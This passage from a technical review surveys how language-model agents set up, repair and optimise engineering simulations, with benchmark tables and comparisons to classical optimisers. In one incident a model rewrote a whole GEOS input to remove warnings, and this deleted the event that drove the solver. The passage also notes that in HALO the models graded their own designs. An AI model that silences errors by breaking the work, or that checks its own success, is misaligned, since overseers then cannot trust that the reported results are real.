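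There is some evidence that the tools help. Ding and Do also tested the seven models on two more instruments, whose reference files they had written themselves and never released. The models passed 10 of 14 attempts with tools and 2 of 14 without. However, this test covered only two instruments, and both are simpler than most of the others.

None of the seven models met the improvement target, even though their tools included a parameter scan and a classical optimiser. The task was to get more scattered neutrons onto a detector by changing the radii of two pinholes, while keeping the width of the pattern within 10% of its original value. A classical search had found a design 2.95 times as good as the baseline, and the target was 80% of that improvement, or about 2.6 times the baseline. The models also failed to solve a similar task that the researchers had used during development, where the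 best known design was 1.47 times as good as the baseline. These results come from only two small tasks, and most of the models were small or cheap.

### A good first design and a working one

NeutronGym's rebuilding tasks test two abilities together, specifying an instrument correctly and getting it to run in the simulator. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in nanophotonics, the design of devices that control light with structures about the size of its wavelength or smaller.

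For the first measurement, the researchers took 20 tasks with known workable designs from their laboratory's earlier projects and wrote three altered versions of each task. A model read the description and had one attempt, without a simulator, to fill in a schema covering geometry, materials, lighting and solver settings. The researchers compared its entries with a human-prepared reference. Six models scored between 93% and 98%.

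The second measurement used the full loop, with up to five designs and one hour per task. Zhang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- In the fixed workflow, the model fills in the schema once per design and ordinary code does the rest.
- The structured agent uses the same schema but plans its own steps, with access to files and a command line.
- The coding agent has the same access and writes its own simulation code instead of using the schema.

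The table shows the results on the 20 laboratory tasks for the five models that took both tests.

| Model | First-step accuracy | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 90% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

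First-step accuracy hardly varies, while success in the loop ranges from 30% to 95%. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the first-step score averages over different parts of a design, and a single wrong material can ruin an otherwise correct design. But Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same schema in two setups, and its success rate was 90% in the fixed workflow and 30% as a structured agent. It could evidently specify these designs, but it couldn't reliably manage the associated files, runs and results.

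HALO's benchmark also includes 32 harder tasks drawn from published papers. Across all 52 tasks and five models, the fixed workflow succeeded in 160 of 260 runs, the coding agent in 145 and the structured agent in 127. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the best result by writing code, completing 43 of 52 tasks compared with 38 in the fixed workflow, but it used more than four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each model tried each task only once with each method, so a difference of five tasks is weak evidence. However, the stronger models generally lost less by writing their own code, or even gained from it, and models have improved since.

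The coding agent and the fixed workflow also failed in different ways. Code, tool and file-path errors account for 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures and none of the fixed workflow's 100. The fixed workflow failed mostly through simulator errors, timeouts and designs that missed their target. All these figures are weakened by the fact that the same model that produced each design also wrote the script that determined whether it had succeeded, though optics experts did look over the evaluators' explanations.

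Zhang and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro records of earlier failed attempts. They chose 16 tasks that it had needed more than one design to solve. Given records of three relevant failures, it solved ten of the 16 tasks with its first design, and total token use fell by 64%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the first design had originally failed on every chosen task, and a rerun without the records would likely have solved some of them on the first design too.

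### Repairing a run that fails

When a simulation stops with an error, most systems send the error log back to the model, which edits the input and reruns the simulation. This cycle resembles the larger design loop, but it aims only to get a result. Retries need a limit, as do rejected designs. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code, rather than the model, sets the retry limit and decides when to stop.

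In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured how much this cycle contributes. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on the 110 basic cases of FoamBench, a test built from OpenFOAM's tutorials. They counted how many cases it had solved within a given number of OpenFOAM commands.

| OpenFOAM commands allowed | Cases solved (of 110) |
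|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 79 |
| 3 | 85 |
| 5 | 99 |
| 10 | 106 |

A typical case needs one command to build the mesh and another to solve, so a limit of two commands leaves none for repair. Shi and Zhang credit repair with the rise from 79 to 106. This somewhat overstates repair's effect, because some cases need a third or fourth command even without errors, for example to set the starting position of a body of water.

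They also told the model to review its files before running the solver, but it solved 106 cases with or without this instruction. Requiring it to read the relevant tutorial first raised the number solved from 89 without a tutorial to 106. Each figure comes from a single run, but a difference of 17 cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

An error log doesn't help when a run ends normally but falls short of the request. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipe-flow case that was supposed to run for 500 iterations. The solver stopped normally after 145 because the input had inherited a stopping rule from a tutorial. The system detected the shortfall by comparing the finished run with the request. The model then removed the rule and reran the solver without changing the mesh or the physical boundary conditions.

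The system has separate stages for planning, writing, running and processing the results. When a check fails, it looks for the earliest stage that could have caused the problem, repairs that stage and repeats all the later ones. This keeps old results from being used as evidence for a new input. Yin and colleagues tested this approach on 63 FoamBench cases, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

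| Version of the system | Runs completed | Results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of the faulty stage | 63 | 35 |
| Retry of the whole case | 57 | 32 |
| No repair | 51 | 31 |
| No repair and no written OpenFOAM guidance | 49 | 23 |

With error repair, every case finished, 12 more than without it, but only four more results were acceptable. The written guidance added eight acceptable results. This fits Shi and Zhang's finding about tutorials. A model that knows how to set up the case has less to repair and makes fewer mistakes that would never appear in an error log.

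### Dividing the work between model and code

Taverniers and colleagues go further and take much of the set-up away from the model. They describe four ways in which inputs written by language models go wrong:

1. The simulator can't accept part of the input, for instance because it refers to an object that doesn't exist.
2. Every part is valid, but the parts contradict one another or the request. A rock layer may have a plausible permeability that belongs to a different layer.
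3. A repair breaks something that was working.
4. The run finishes, and nobody notices that its set-up is wrong.

During development, a GEOS input was producing warnings about its scheduled events, and the model rewrote the whole file to get rid of them. The rewrite removed the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without taking a single time step.

In their system, the model interprets the request, chooses how to build the geometry and writes the parts of the input that no rule covers. If a run fails and no standard correction applies, the model reads the error messages and proposes an edit. Ordinary code does whatever follows from a rule or formula. It sizes the mesh, converts units and connects the parts of the file. It also uses the fluid's density to calculate the starting pressure at each depth, which a model might otherwise guess.

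The main test used two problems about storing carbon dioxide underground, one with a rising plume of gas and one with a pair of wells. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input ten times under each of four configurations, without repair. The researchers accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed physics checks and matched the request.

| Configuration (each adds to the one above) | Inputs in a valid format | Simulations accepted |
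|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Code that corrects names, units and links | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Code that calculates starting conditions and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation fixed all of the format errors but none of the physics errors. With documentation and corrected links, all ten plume attempts still had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. The correcting code shows no benefit in this table, but it helped once the starting conditions were right. When the researchers reran 20 saved inputs with the calculating code switched on, they accepted 9 without the corrections and all 20 with them.

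Taverniers and colleagues had used the same two problems while writing the code, so the perfect score shows only that the rules work on the problems they were written for. A new kind of problem would need new rules. Results on OpenFOAM were more modest. For a collapsing column of water, with written instructions but no example files, similar code raised the share of passing cases from 10% to between 50% and 60%.

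When this system starts from an existing input file, the model must name the exact attribute or element to change in each repair. Code edits a copy and checks the format, the physical limits and whether the parts that must be preserved are intact. If any check fails, the system keeps the old file. It doesn't repeat an edit that left the same error, and it stops after at most 20 attempts.

To test error repair, the researchers damaged three working inputs, breaking a reference in two of them and deleting a table of fluid properties from the third. GEOS could not run any of the damaged inputs, and the model repaired each with one local edit. After one of the repairs, the pressures, stresses and displacements matched the undamaged run in all 495 comparisons. The system also made no changes to the undamaged inputs. But the researchers chose faults that their system already had a way to repair,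 so these results are weak evidence that it can repair unfamiliar ones.

They also tried a second language model call as a critic, which checked inputs before the simulation ran for contradictions that the coded checks had missed. It found all 12 planted contradictions, but it approved only one of 12 correct inputs and sent the other 11 to a person for review, so they left it out of the main system. One of its accepted corrections also changed an unrelated output setting.

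### What a pass rate counts

Pass rates for simulation agents have looked high for some time. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) collects several early ones for OpenFOAM: 86.9% for MetaOpenFOAM 2.0, 83.6% for Foam-Agent, and 82.6% on the first attempt for a small model trained specifically for the task. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't all measure the same thing. According to Shi and Zhang, the tests for MetaOpenFOAM and the small model mainly checked that the case ran, though a language model also judged MetaOpenFOAM's output. *VFEAgent* similarly counts an Abaqus job as a success if it finishes and leaves a readable output file.

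Some early work did measure more than whether runs finished. The survey *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) notes that the agent ChatCFD finished 82.1% of its cases but scored only 68.1% for physical fidelity. It also warns against comparing success rates from different studies. Foam-Agent's later figure of 88.2% on FoamBench is an example of the problem. The survey gives it as the share of runs that finished, but Shi and Zhang compare it with their own 96.4%, which counts only cases whose velocity and pressure fields closely match a reference solution.

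That 96.4%, from September 2026, is among the best current figures for basic fluid cases. Finite element results are more mixed. Each FEABench problem requires computing a specific number with COMSOL, a commercial simulator, and errors of up to 10% are accepted. According to *CAX-Agent*, 88% of the generated commands in the original study could run, but solving a whole problem remained difficult. In Shi and Zhang's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still solved only 5 of 15 problems each, no more than the original system. *MarkovSim* (2026) reports a better result, with 16 of 18 runs within 10% of the reference, but on six problems chosen for that study. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 97.8% over 1,369 finite element runs, but 805 of them came from an automated sweep through eight prepared studies, which is much easier than solving a new problem each time.

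The strictest recent test is probably the one Yin and colleagues published in November. They accept a result only if the run finishes, the numerical solution is sound, and the requested quantities agree with a reference or meet the stated physical conditions. On FoamBench, including its 16 advanced cases, their system finished 123 of 126 runs, and 52 passed, while Foam-Agent finished 75, and 5 passed. The older agents may have scored lower because the test used a newer version of OpenFOAM than they were built for. All the systems ran on the same inexpensive model.

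Yin and colleagues also wrote 100 harder tasks, including car aerodynamics, pumps and supersonic jets. Their system finished 72 and passed 6, while the three older agents passed none. In 56 tasks, the numerical solution was sound but the result still failed. In 51 of those, the agent extracted the requested quantities, but at least one was wrong.

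## How results are passed back to the model

Even a small simulation produces more numbers than a language model can usefully read. For the stent, Abaqus computed values for about 37,000 mesh cells at every stage of the expansion. A model's *context*, the text it can take into account at once, is limited and costs money to fill, so whoever builds the loop has to choose which results the model receives and in what form. In most experiments so far, models produced better designs when they received measurements as well as a score. Adding more detail helped less, and less consistently.

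### Seven forms of feedback

The table shows seven ways to describe the first cantilever design, the 10 mm steel bar whose tip sank by 16.7 mm.

| Form | Feedback on the 10 mm bar | What survives | Context used | Revision it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Fail" | Whether the design is valid | One word | Trying something else |
| Single score | "Score 16" | Which of two designs is better | One number | Keeping changes that improve the score |
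| Score with margins | "Mass 1.18 kg; deflection 16.7 mm, limit 2 mm" | The distance from each limit | A line per limit | Calculating how large a change to make |
| Table by named feature | "Inner half causes 14.6 mm, outer half 2.1 mm" | Where the problem arises | A line per feature | Changing one part and leaving the rest |
| Written diagnosis | "Too thin near the wall" | The writer's explanation | A few sentences | Following the advice, right or wrong |
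| Plot | A picture of the bent bar | Shapes and trends, but few exact values | Roughly a page of text | Reacting to a pattern that nobody thought to measure |
| Full data, queried with code | A file with the deflection at every point | Everything the simulator saved | Depends on the queries | Answering questions that nobody anticipated |

When the result passed back to the model was "16.7 mm, limit 2 mm", one more simulation was enough. If the result had been only "fail", a model that knew the right thickness was between 10 and 40 mm would have needed six more simulations to find it to within half a millimetre, halving the range each time.

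The single score in the table adds the mass in kilograms to the excess deflection in millimetres. A score of 16 could come from a 1 kg bar that bends 15 mm too far or from a 16 kg bar that hardly bends, and the two bars need opposite changes.

A table of results by feature can lead the model to a revision that the margins alone do not suggest. In a uniform cantilever, the half next to the wall causes seven eighths of the tip deflection. If the two halves can have different thicknesses, the model can try 23 mm for the inner half and 14 mm for the outer one. The tip then sinks by 1.96 mm, and the bar is about 10% lighter than the uniform 20.5 mm bar. The names in the table have to match those the model can use in its next design, as they did in the stent digest.

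### Three levels of detail in a machine-building game

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these forms directly. The models worked in *Besiege*, a computer game with simplified physics in which players build machines from standard blocks such as wheels, hinges and springs. They had to build a machine that throws a boulder as far as possible, then improve it over five rounds of search.

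In the score-only condition, the model that edits the machine received a single number. Basic feedback added the boulder's greatest distance and height, and its position every 0.2 seconds. Full feedback also included details that another agent, the "environment querier", requested about particular blocks, such as how the throwing arm turned during the first second.

| Model | Score only | Basic feedback | Full feedback |
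|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 (13.2) | 14.9 (19.8) | 15.7 (18.2) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5.8 (6.1) | 8.5 (9.1) | 9.1 (9.3) |
| o3 | 7.1 (10.2) | 4.1 (8.6) | 5.3 (11.1) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.8 (5.6) | 4.1 (6.9) | 5.2 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 (5.2) | 4.4 (6.0) | 4.8 (4.9) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 4.8 (5.1) | 4.9 (4.9) | 4.6 (4.8) |

*Mean throwing score, with the best machine's score in brackets.*

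Averaged over the six models, the mean score rises from 5.5 to 6.8 with basic feedback and to 7.5 with full feedback, so most of the gain came from a few standard measurements. For the best machine, which is the one a designer would build, the average score rises from 7.5 to 9.2 with basic feedback and is 9.1 with full feedback, so the requested details did not improve it.

The boulder's path is useful feedback because a machine that throws too steeply and one that drops the boulder early can reach the same distance, and only their paths differ. But o3 had its best average when it received only the score, and Doubao's average hardly changed. These exceptions may be chance, since each average under full feedback covers only two to six working machines, and o3's scores varied by as much as their mean. The models are also more than a year old.

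The game can record the position, orientation, speed and condition of every block throughout a run. Zhang and colleagues did not pass these raw trajectories to the model because they judged that the data could be too long for its context and too low-level for it to interpret. They didn't test this, and it applies less to an agent that can search a file with its own code.

In one test, an "inspector" model read each new design and listed its likely faults before the first revision, without running any simulation. With this critique, Gemini's revised machines averaged 8.2 instead of 5.7. But o3's averaged zero instead of 3.1, so a diagnosis made without simulation can make the revised designs worse.

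Giving the model a record of earlier edits and their outcomes also had mixed effects. Without the record, the share of edits that produced a valid machine fell from 94% to 54% for Claude Opus 4 but rose from 83% to 92% for Qwen3-Coder.

### Removing feedback one layer at a time

A throwing machine at least gets a score for its throw. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, built a loop for continuum robots, flexible arms and grippers that bend when motors pull on tendons, in which the designing model never learns how well its robot performs. GPT-5 writes each robot as a file for the MuJoCo simulator and receives up to four kinds of feedback:

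- A physical check loads the file, runs the actuators and applies fixed rules to the symptoms. A sensor reading that never changes, for example, suggests an actuator that does nothing.
- A scene integrator, also a language model, fits the robot into the task's surroundings and repeats the physical check.
- A judge, another language model, reads the whole file and writes a critique of missing parts or a poor fit to the task.
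- A person can add comments.

Training starts only after this loop has ended, when a standard procedure teaches each robot to move. Chen and colleagues then count a robot as valid if it completes training without physical faults, and as successful if it does its task. They removed the layers in turn on two tasks.

| Feedback | Valid, button pushing | Successful | Valid, crossing flat ground | Successful |
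|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, with human comments | 100% | 76% | 100% | 60% |
| All automatic layers | 100% | 71% | 100% | 53% |
| No judge | 100% | 60% | 80% | 33% |
| No scene integrator | 87% | 53% | 80% | 40% |
| Neither of these two | 93% | 60% | 73% | 33% |
| No physical check | 0% | – | 0% | – |

Only the result in the last row is decisive. Without the physical check, the model was not told that its file would not load or that its robot collapsed at once, so nothing prompted it to repair either fault. The check provides the same benefit as sending error logs back to a model that writes OpenFOAM files.

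The other differences are small. If Chen and colleagues made 15 designs per task here, as they did in their main tests, removing the judge led to three fewer successful robots on flat ground. Removing the scene integrator as well led to no further loss. The human comments came with an extra round of revision, which might have helped by itself.

Across all 14 tasks in the main tests, 96% of the robots were valid but only about 27% did their task. The feedback may help explain this gap, since it covered whether a robot worked physically but not whether it reached the button. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of feedback on performance as a limitation. The training may also have contributed, because they used the same basic procedure for every robot without tuning it to any of them.

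### Side information

Many loops send diagnostic details back in a format of their own. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, propose a standard one. Their software improves anything that a user can write as text, from a prompt to a program. The user supplies an *evaluator*, a function that tests a candidate and returns a score. It can also return *side information*, which is any material that might help the model to see what went wrong. For the cantilever, the evaluator's last line might be:

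```
return score, {"mass_kg": 1.18, "deflection_mm": 16.7, "limit_mm": 2.0}
```

Side information can be text (such as an error message), structured data (such as a result for each test), or images. The model reads it and diagnoses the failure before writing the next candidate. Ordinary code uses the score to decide which candidates to keep, so the builder of a loop can add explanatory detail without changing the objective. The roles of side information and the score are not completely separate, because the search can also keep a candidate that is the best on one of several sub-scores.

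Agrawal and colleagues compared giving the model side information with giving it scores alone on three kinds of problem. None of the problems uses a physical simulator, but the evaluator has the same role in the loop.

| Problem | Score only | With side information |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square, share of the best known total | 94% | 100% |
| Programs for graphics processors, share at least 10% faster than the standard version | 13% | 32% |
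| Writing a prompt, final test score | 82.5 | 86.3 |

In the prompt task, the search reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 trial runs with side information and about 600 without it. In circle packing, the evaluator returned the circles' positions, the size of each overlap and a picture. These details showed whether the circles were badly placed or too small, two problems that need different algorithms.

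The comparison probably overstates the value of measurements. For the graphics programs, the side information included relevant passages from the manual, which would help even a programmer who had never run the code. In the prompt task, the side information was sub-scores, so some of the benefit may have come from the way the search selects candidates. Agrawal and colleagues also note that choosing good side information takes expertise, and that experts designed the side information they tested.

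### A controller that reads thirteen numbers

A very short digest can be enough when the model has only a few settings to choose. *Large Language Models as Optimization Controllers* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses such a digest in topology optimisation, where a conventional algorithm decides where to put material inside a block. The algorithm gives each cell of the mesh a density *ρ* between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). To discourage intermediate densities, which are hard to manufacture, the simulator makes a cell's stiffness roughly proportional to *ρᵖ*. With *p* = 3, a cell of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid cell but has only about an eighth of its stiffness.

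Engineers usually raise *p* gradually, together with a sharpness setting *β* that pushes densities towards 0 or 1. If they raise *β* too early, the algorithm gets stuck on a poor layout. In the new system, a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, adjusts the solver's parameters every five iterations but does not draw the structure itself. It sets *p*, *β*, the filter radius (which controls the smallest feature size) and the largest change in density allowed per iteration.

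Its decisions rest mainly on six measures of the solver's state:

- compliance, which is lower for a stiffer structure
- grayness, the extent of half-dense material
- the number of iterations without improvement
- an index of checkerboard patterns, which are a numerical artefact
- the share of the block's volume in use
- the share of the iteration budget already spent

With trends and other derived values, the prompt contains thirteen numbers in all. Grayness is

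G = (4/N) Σ ρ(1 − ρ)

summed over all *N* cells. It is 0 if every cell is solid or empty and 1 if every cell is half-dense.

| Structure | Fixed settings | Best conventional schedule | Language model | Model against best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantilever, 2D | 80.98 | 76.47 | 76.41 | −0.1% |
| Supported beam, 2D | 102.28 | 96.50 | 94.65 | −1.9% |
| L-shaped bracket, 2D | 46.33 | 43.44 | 43.03 | −0.9% |
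| Cantilever, 3D | 4.860 | 3.998 | 3.981 | −0.4% |
| Supported beam, 3D | 6.429 | 5.442 | 5.430 | −0.2% |

*Final compliance, averaged over five runs.*

Yang and colleagues emphasise gains of 5.7% to 18.1% over the fixed settings. But conventional schedules achieve most of that gain, and the model beats the best of them by less than 2%. On shorter runs with a coarser mesh, the model narrowly lost to a conventional schedule on two of three structures.

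The researchers also tested a fixed four-stage schedule that ignored the solver's state. On the 2D structures, its final compliance was 4% to 9% higher than the model's, and they conclude that the model's gain came from reacting to the measurements. But the test doesn't isolate that effect, because the timing also differed. The schedule had raised *β* to 32 by iteration 80, while the advice in the model's prompt was to keep *β* between 1 and 4 until iteration 150. The model could have beaten the schedule just by following better-timed advice.

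The run logs also show how a short digest can mislead. Ordinary code caps *β* at 8 whenever grayness exceeds 0.20. For about 40 iterations of one run, grayness was slightly above that threshold, yet the model repeatedly described it as "low". The digest gave the value without the threshold. Another entry, "grayness slope", was calculated from recent changes in compliance, so a model that took the name literally would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the material.

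### Plots that a second model reads

A plot can show a whole process over time, but in some loops the model that chooses the next simulation never receives the plots. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing drug crystallisation, built on GPT-4o. An "Operator" agent writes the code that runs each simulation and receives the text results. The plots go to an "Interpreter", a model that can process images, which describes them in words. A "Reporter" combines everything into an answer for the engineer.

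This keeps images out of the Operator's context, but the Interpreter has to choose what to describe before anyone knows the next question. It may misread an axis or leave out a small bump that later matters, and someone who sees only the description can't correct the misreading or recover the missing detail. In this system, the descriptions appear to go only into the final answer, so a pattern visible only in a plot would not affect the next experiment.

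In one example, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. The system compared two cooling rates, found that the faster one gave larger crystals and recommended cooling faster still. Its answer included the direction of the effect but not the crystal size at either rate, so the user could not tell how much faster to cool or whether 50 micrometres was achievable. The example doesn't show whether the Interpreter or a later step left out the sizes.

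Two specialists rated the correctness of the system's answers on five tasks at 4.1 out of 5, and below 3 when the system had no simulations. Xia and colleagues did not compare the plot descriptions with the underlying numbers, or with letting the Operator see the plots, so the drawbacks of the extra step are unknown.

Zhang and colleagues provide a little evidence on direct viewing from the machine-building game. They ran the coding agent Codex with and without access to images. After feedback, its throwing machines scored an average of 5.9 with images and 1.4 without. But the version with images already led by 1.4 to 0.3 before it had viewed any, and the best machines of the two versions scored almost the same. Sending the important numbers along with the plot, as NeutronGym does, is safer.

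### When detail helps and when it distracts

Full records avoid the risk that a summary leaves out the one fact that matters. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) tested the value of full records outside simulation by having Claude Code improve a *harness*, the program around a language model that builds its prompts and processes its answers. Claude Code could search files containing earlier harnesses, their scores and complete traces of what happened on each example. It read a median of 82 files per round, using search commands instead of loading everything into its context.

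Another version gave the agent scores but no traces. Adding traces raised the overall result only from 0.604 to 0.611 and average accuracy across 17 subject areas from 63.9% to 64.1%. Results in single areas changed much more. With traces, accuracy rose from 72% to 79% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 84% to 74% on a fact-checking test. The agent did better with traces in ten areas and worse in seven.

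Mukherjee and Tanjim emphasize the safety results more, where traces raised the score from 0.754 to 0.781. That gain came from one of the three safety tests, and feedback with scores alone did slightly better on the other two. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that full records always help, even when an agent can search them.

Detailed results help most when the score doesn't show what caused a failure and the model can change the part responsible. If the two halves of the cantilever can have different thicknesses, reporting that the inner half causes most of the deflection lets the model design a lighter bar. If the bar must have a single thickness, the same information only takes up context, which was the main expense in Astra's stent run.

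A sensible default for most loops is a short table that lists every limit beside its measurement, plus a file of the full results that the model can query with code. Designs may improve after richer feedback without the model having used the measurements, so some researchers shuffle or withhold them as a control.

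## How the next design is chosen, and how this compares with classical optimisers

In the stent run, Astra used the simulation results to choose the next design almost unaided. In other loops, ordinary code makes part of the choice. It may undo a bad revision, keep a pool of good designs or tune the numbers itself. A classical optimiser makes the whole choice without a language model. Language models have often needed fewer simulations than classical optimisers on engineering problems that the model can recognise, but much of that advantage disappears when researchers hide what the problem is.

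### Four revision schemes

The simplest scheme is the basic loop, in which the model reads the history and proposes again, as in the truss experiments. The prompt holds everything the search has learned, so a misleading history can send the search in the wrong direction. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested this on the design of vibration energy harvesters, small beams that turn shaking into electricity. Four models were given a history in which earlier steps had pushed the design the wrong way. On 36 tasks, they recovered a valid design 50% of the time. When ordinary code replaced the history with a short summary (the latest design, the best valid one and the limits still broken), the rate rose to 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 31% to 64%, while GPT-5.4 didn't improve at all.

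Greedy acceptance adds a rule that only improvements count.

```
best = starting design
while simulations remain:
    design = model(specification, history, best)
    if design is valid and cost(design) < cost(best):
        best = design
    # either way, the next revision starts from best
```

A run can no longer drift away from a good design, but it also can't go through a worse design to reach a better one. If two changes improve the design only when combined, the model has to make both at once.

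A population scheme keeps several good designs and has the model write new ones from them.

```
pool = starting designs
for each round:
    parents = the K best designs in pool
    children = M new designs that the model writes after reading parents
    simulate the children and add them to pool
```

In the fourth scheme, the model chooses the structure, such as an equation or a list of connections, and a numerical method finds the best numbers for it.

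```
while simulations remain:
    structure = model(specification, history)
    numbers = numerical method(structure), which calls the simulator repeatedly
    add structure, numbers and results to history
```

### Structure from the model, numbers from gradients

The Modelica experiments of 2023 already had this split, with ChatGPT connecting the components and an optimiser choosing their values. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers*, turned it into a general method, which they call the Scientific Generative Agent. It solves one optimisation problem inside another:

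minimise L(E, θ*) over structures E, where θ* is the θ that minimises L(E, θ)

Here *L* is the error to reduce, *E* the structure and *θ* the numbers that go with it.

In half of the tasks, the system had to work out a material's constitutive law, the rule that gives its internal forces from its deformation, by matching a recording of how the material moved. The model writes the law as a short program and marks which constants are free, such as the stiffness. The simulator is differentiable, so it also computes how the error would change with each constant, and the numerical method uses this to choose which way to adjust them. The model then receives feedback on how the error fell and by how much. One search started from a purely elastic solid and had to arrive at a slightly compressible fluid. No choice of stiffness can turn the first law into the second, so the search had to change the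 equation itself.

In the other tasks, the model designed molecules with given quantum-mechanical properties. It specified which atoms were bonded, and the numerical method adjusted the atoms' positions.

The system also uses a population of solutions: in each of five rounds, the model reads the five best and writes 16 new ones, four at a low randomness setting and twelve at a high one. Ma and colleagues found that the low-randomness solutions often repeated earlier ones, and that many of the high-randomness solutions were invalid or too random to be informative. Dropping the low-randomness solutions still made the result worse on six of the eight tasks.

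Removing the numerical optimiser did far more damage. With it, the final error was at most 0.21 on the four material tasks and 0.54 on the four molecule tasks. Without it, the error was between 68 and 517 on the materials and between 0.9 and 9.1 on the molecules, and an earlier system did better than this version on four of the eight tasks. Part of this gap comes from extra computing, because every inner optimisation runs the simulator many times and the comparison counts only the model's proposals. But gradients also find a value such as a stiffness to several digits better and more efficiently than a language model can by guessing.

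Many simulators can't supply gradients. The inner method then has to work from scores alone, which takes more simulations.

### Propose, project and evaluate

*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) tests a plain loop and a split one on two simplified particle detectors. It compares the results with designs from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by trial and error to earn a high score.

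One detector is a calorimeter, which measures a particle's energy by stopping it in a block of dense material with thin sensor layers inside. The block is 1.5 m deep. Each layer is 0.12, 0.15 or 0.20 mm thick, and all the layers together may be at most 6 mm thick, so a design that uses the whole allowance has 30 to 50 layers. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The model reads the rules, the targets and the best designs so far, and returns a list of positions and thicknesses.
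2. Ordinary code *projects* this list onto the set of allowed designs. It sorts the layers, changes each thickness to an allowed one, removes layers that overlap or lie outside the block, and cuts the list off when the total gets too thick.
3. The simulator computes how widely the energy readings scatter for two kinds of particle at two energies. The score subtracts a penalty for every percentage point above a target.
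4. If the design beats the record, it joins those that the model will see in later prompts.

Projection means that no proposal is discarded for breaking a rule, although the design that the simulator tests may differ from the one the model proposed. The fourth step adds only record-breaking designs to the prompt, so the model gets no information about failed designs and may propose them again.

The other detector is a spectrometer, which measures a particle's momentum from how much a magnet bends its path. The model places tracking stations along a 20 m length and sets how finely each station's surface is divided.

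Each of four models made 350 proposals per detector. In a separate set of runs, the classical optimiser BOBYQA refined each proposal. BOBYQA fits a simple curved surface to the scores near the current design, moves to the best point within a small *trust region* where the fit should be accurate, and repeats. It could move layers and stations but not change their type. The table shows the total percentage points by which each best design misses its targets.

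| Source of the design | Calorimeter | With refinement | Spectrometer | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 15.4 | – | 9.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.5 | 57.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 | – | 0.5 | – |

The models alone closed much of the gap between even spacing and RL but never matched RL. With refinement, Gemini's calorimeter design came within the statistical uncertainty of the RL design, and two models came close to RL on the spectrometer.

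The figure of 57.0 looks more like an error in the table or in the scoring than an effect of the fixed layer types, which refinement can't correct. Zoccheddu and colleagues attribute it to the layer types, but their loop keeps a refined design only if its score rises, and by the published formula this one is far worse than even spacing.

The number of simulations also differed greatly. The refined runs used 100 proposals with 100 optimiser steps each, or about 10,000 evaluations, compared with 350. The paper doesn't report how many designs RL tested. The calorimeter prompt also included instructions not to space layers uniformly and to use nearly all of the thickness allowance, so some of the models' lead over the evenly spaced design came from the people who wrote the prompt.

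### Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES

Two classical optimisers appear in most of the fairer comparisons. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and uses it to give each untested design a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. In a common version, the optimiser next tests the design with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose κ is 1, design A has a μ of 10 and a σ of 1, and design B has a μ of 9 and a σ of 3. The optimiser tests B, because its total is 12 and A's is 11, even though A has the higher predicted score. It then refits the model with the simulation result and chooses again. A variant called TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) compares where good and poor designs have turned up so far and samples where good ones are relatively common. TPE handles on/off choices well.

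*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a cloud of promising designs, described by a centre, an overall size and a shape. It draws a batch of designs from the cloud, simulates them, moves the centre towards the better ones and stretches the cloud in directions that produced better designs. It can learn, for example, that a beam's length and thickness should grow together. Describing the shape alone takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers for n design values, which is 21 for six values and about 1.4 million for the stent's 1,650. CMA-ES therefore needs several batches before the cloud is very informative, and far more when there are many design values.

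Both methods start with no information about the task and adjust a numerical state after every result. A language model in a loop starts with what it learned in training, and during the run its weights stay fixed while its prompt changes.

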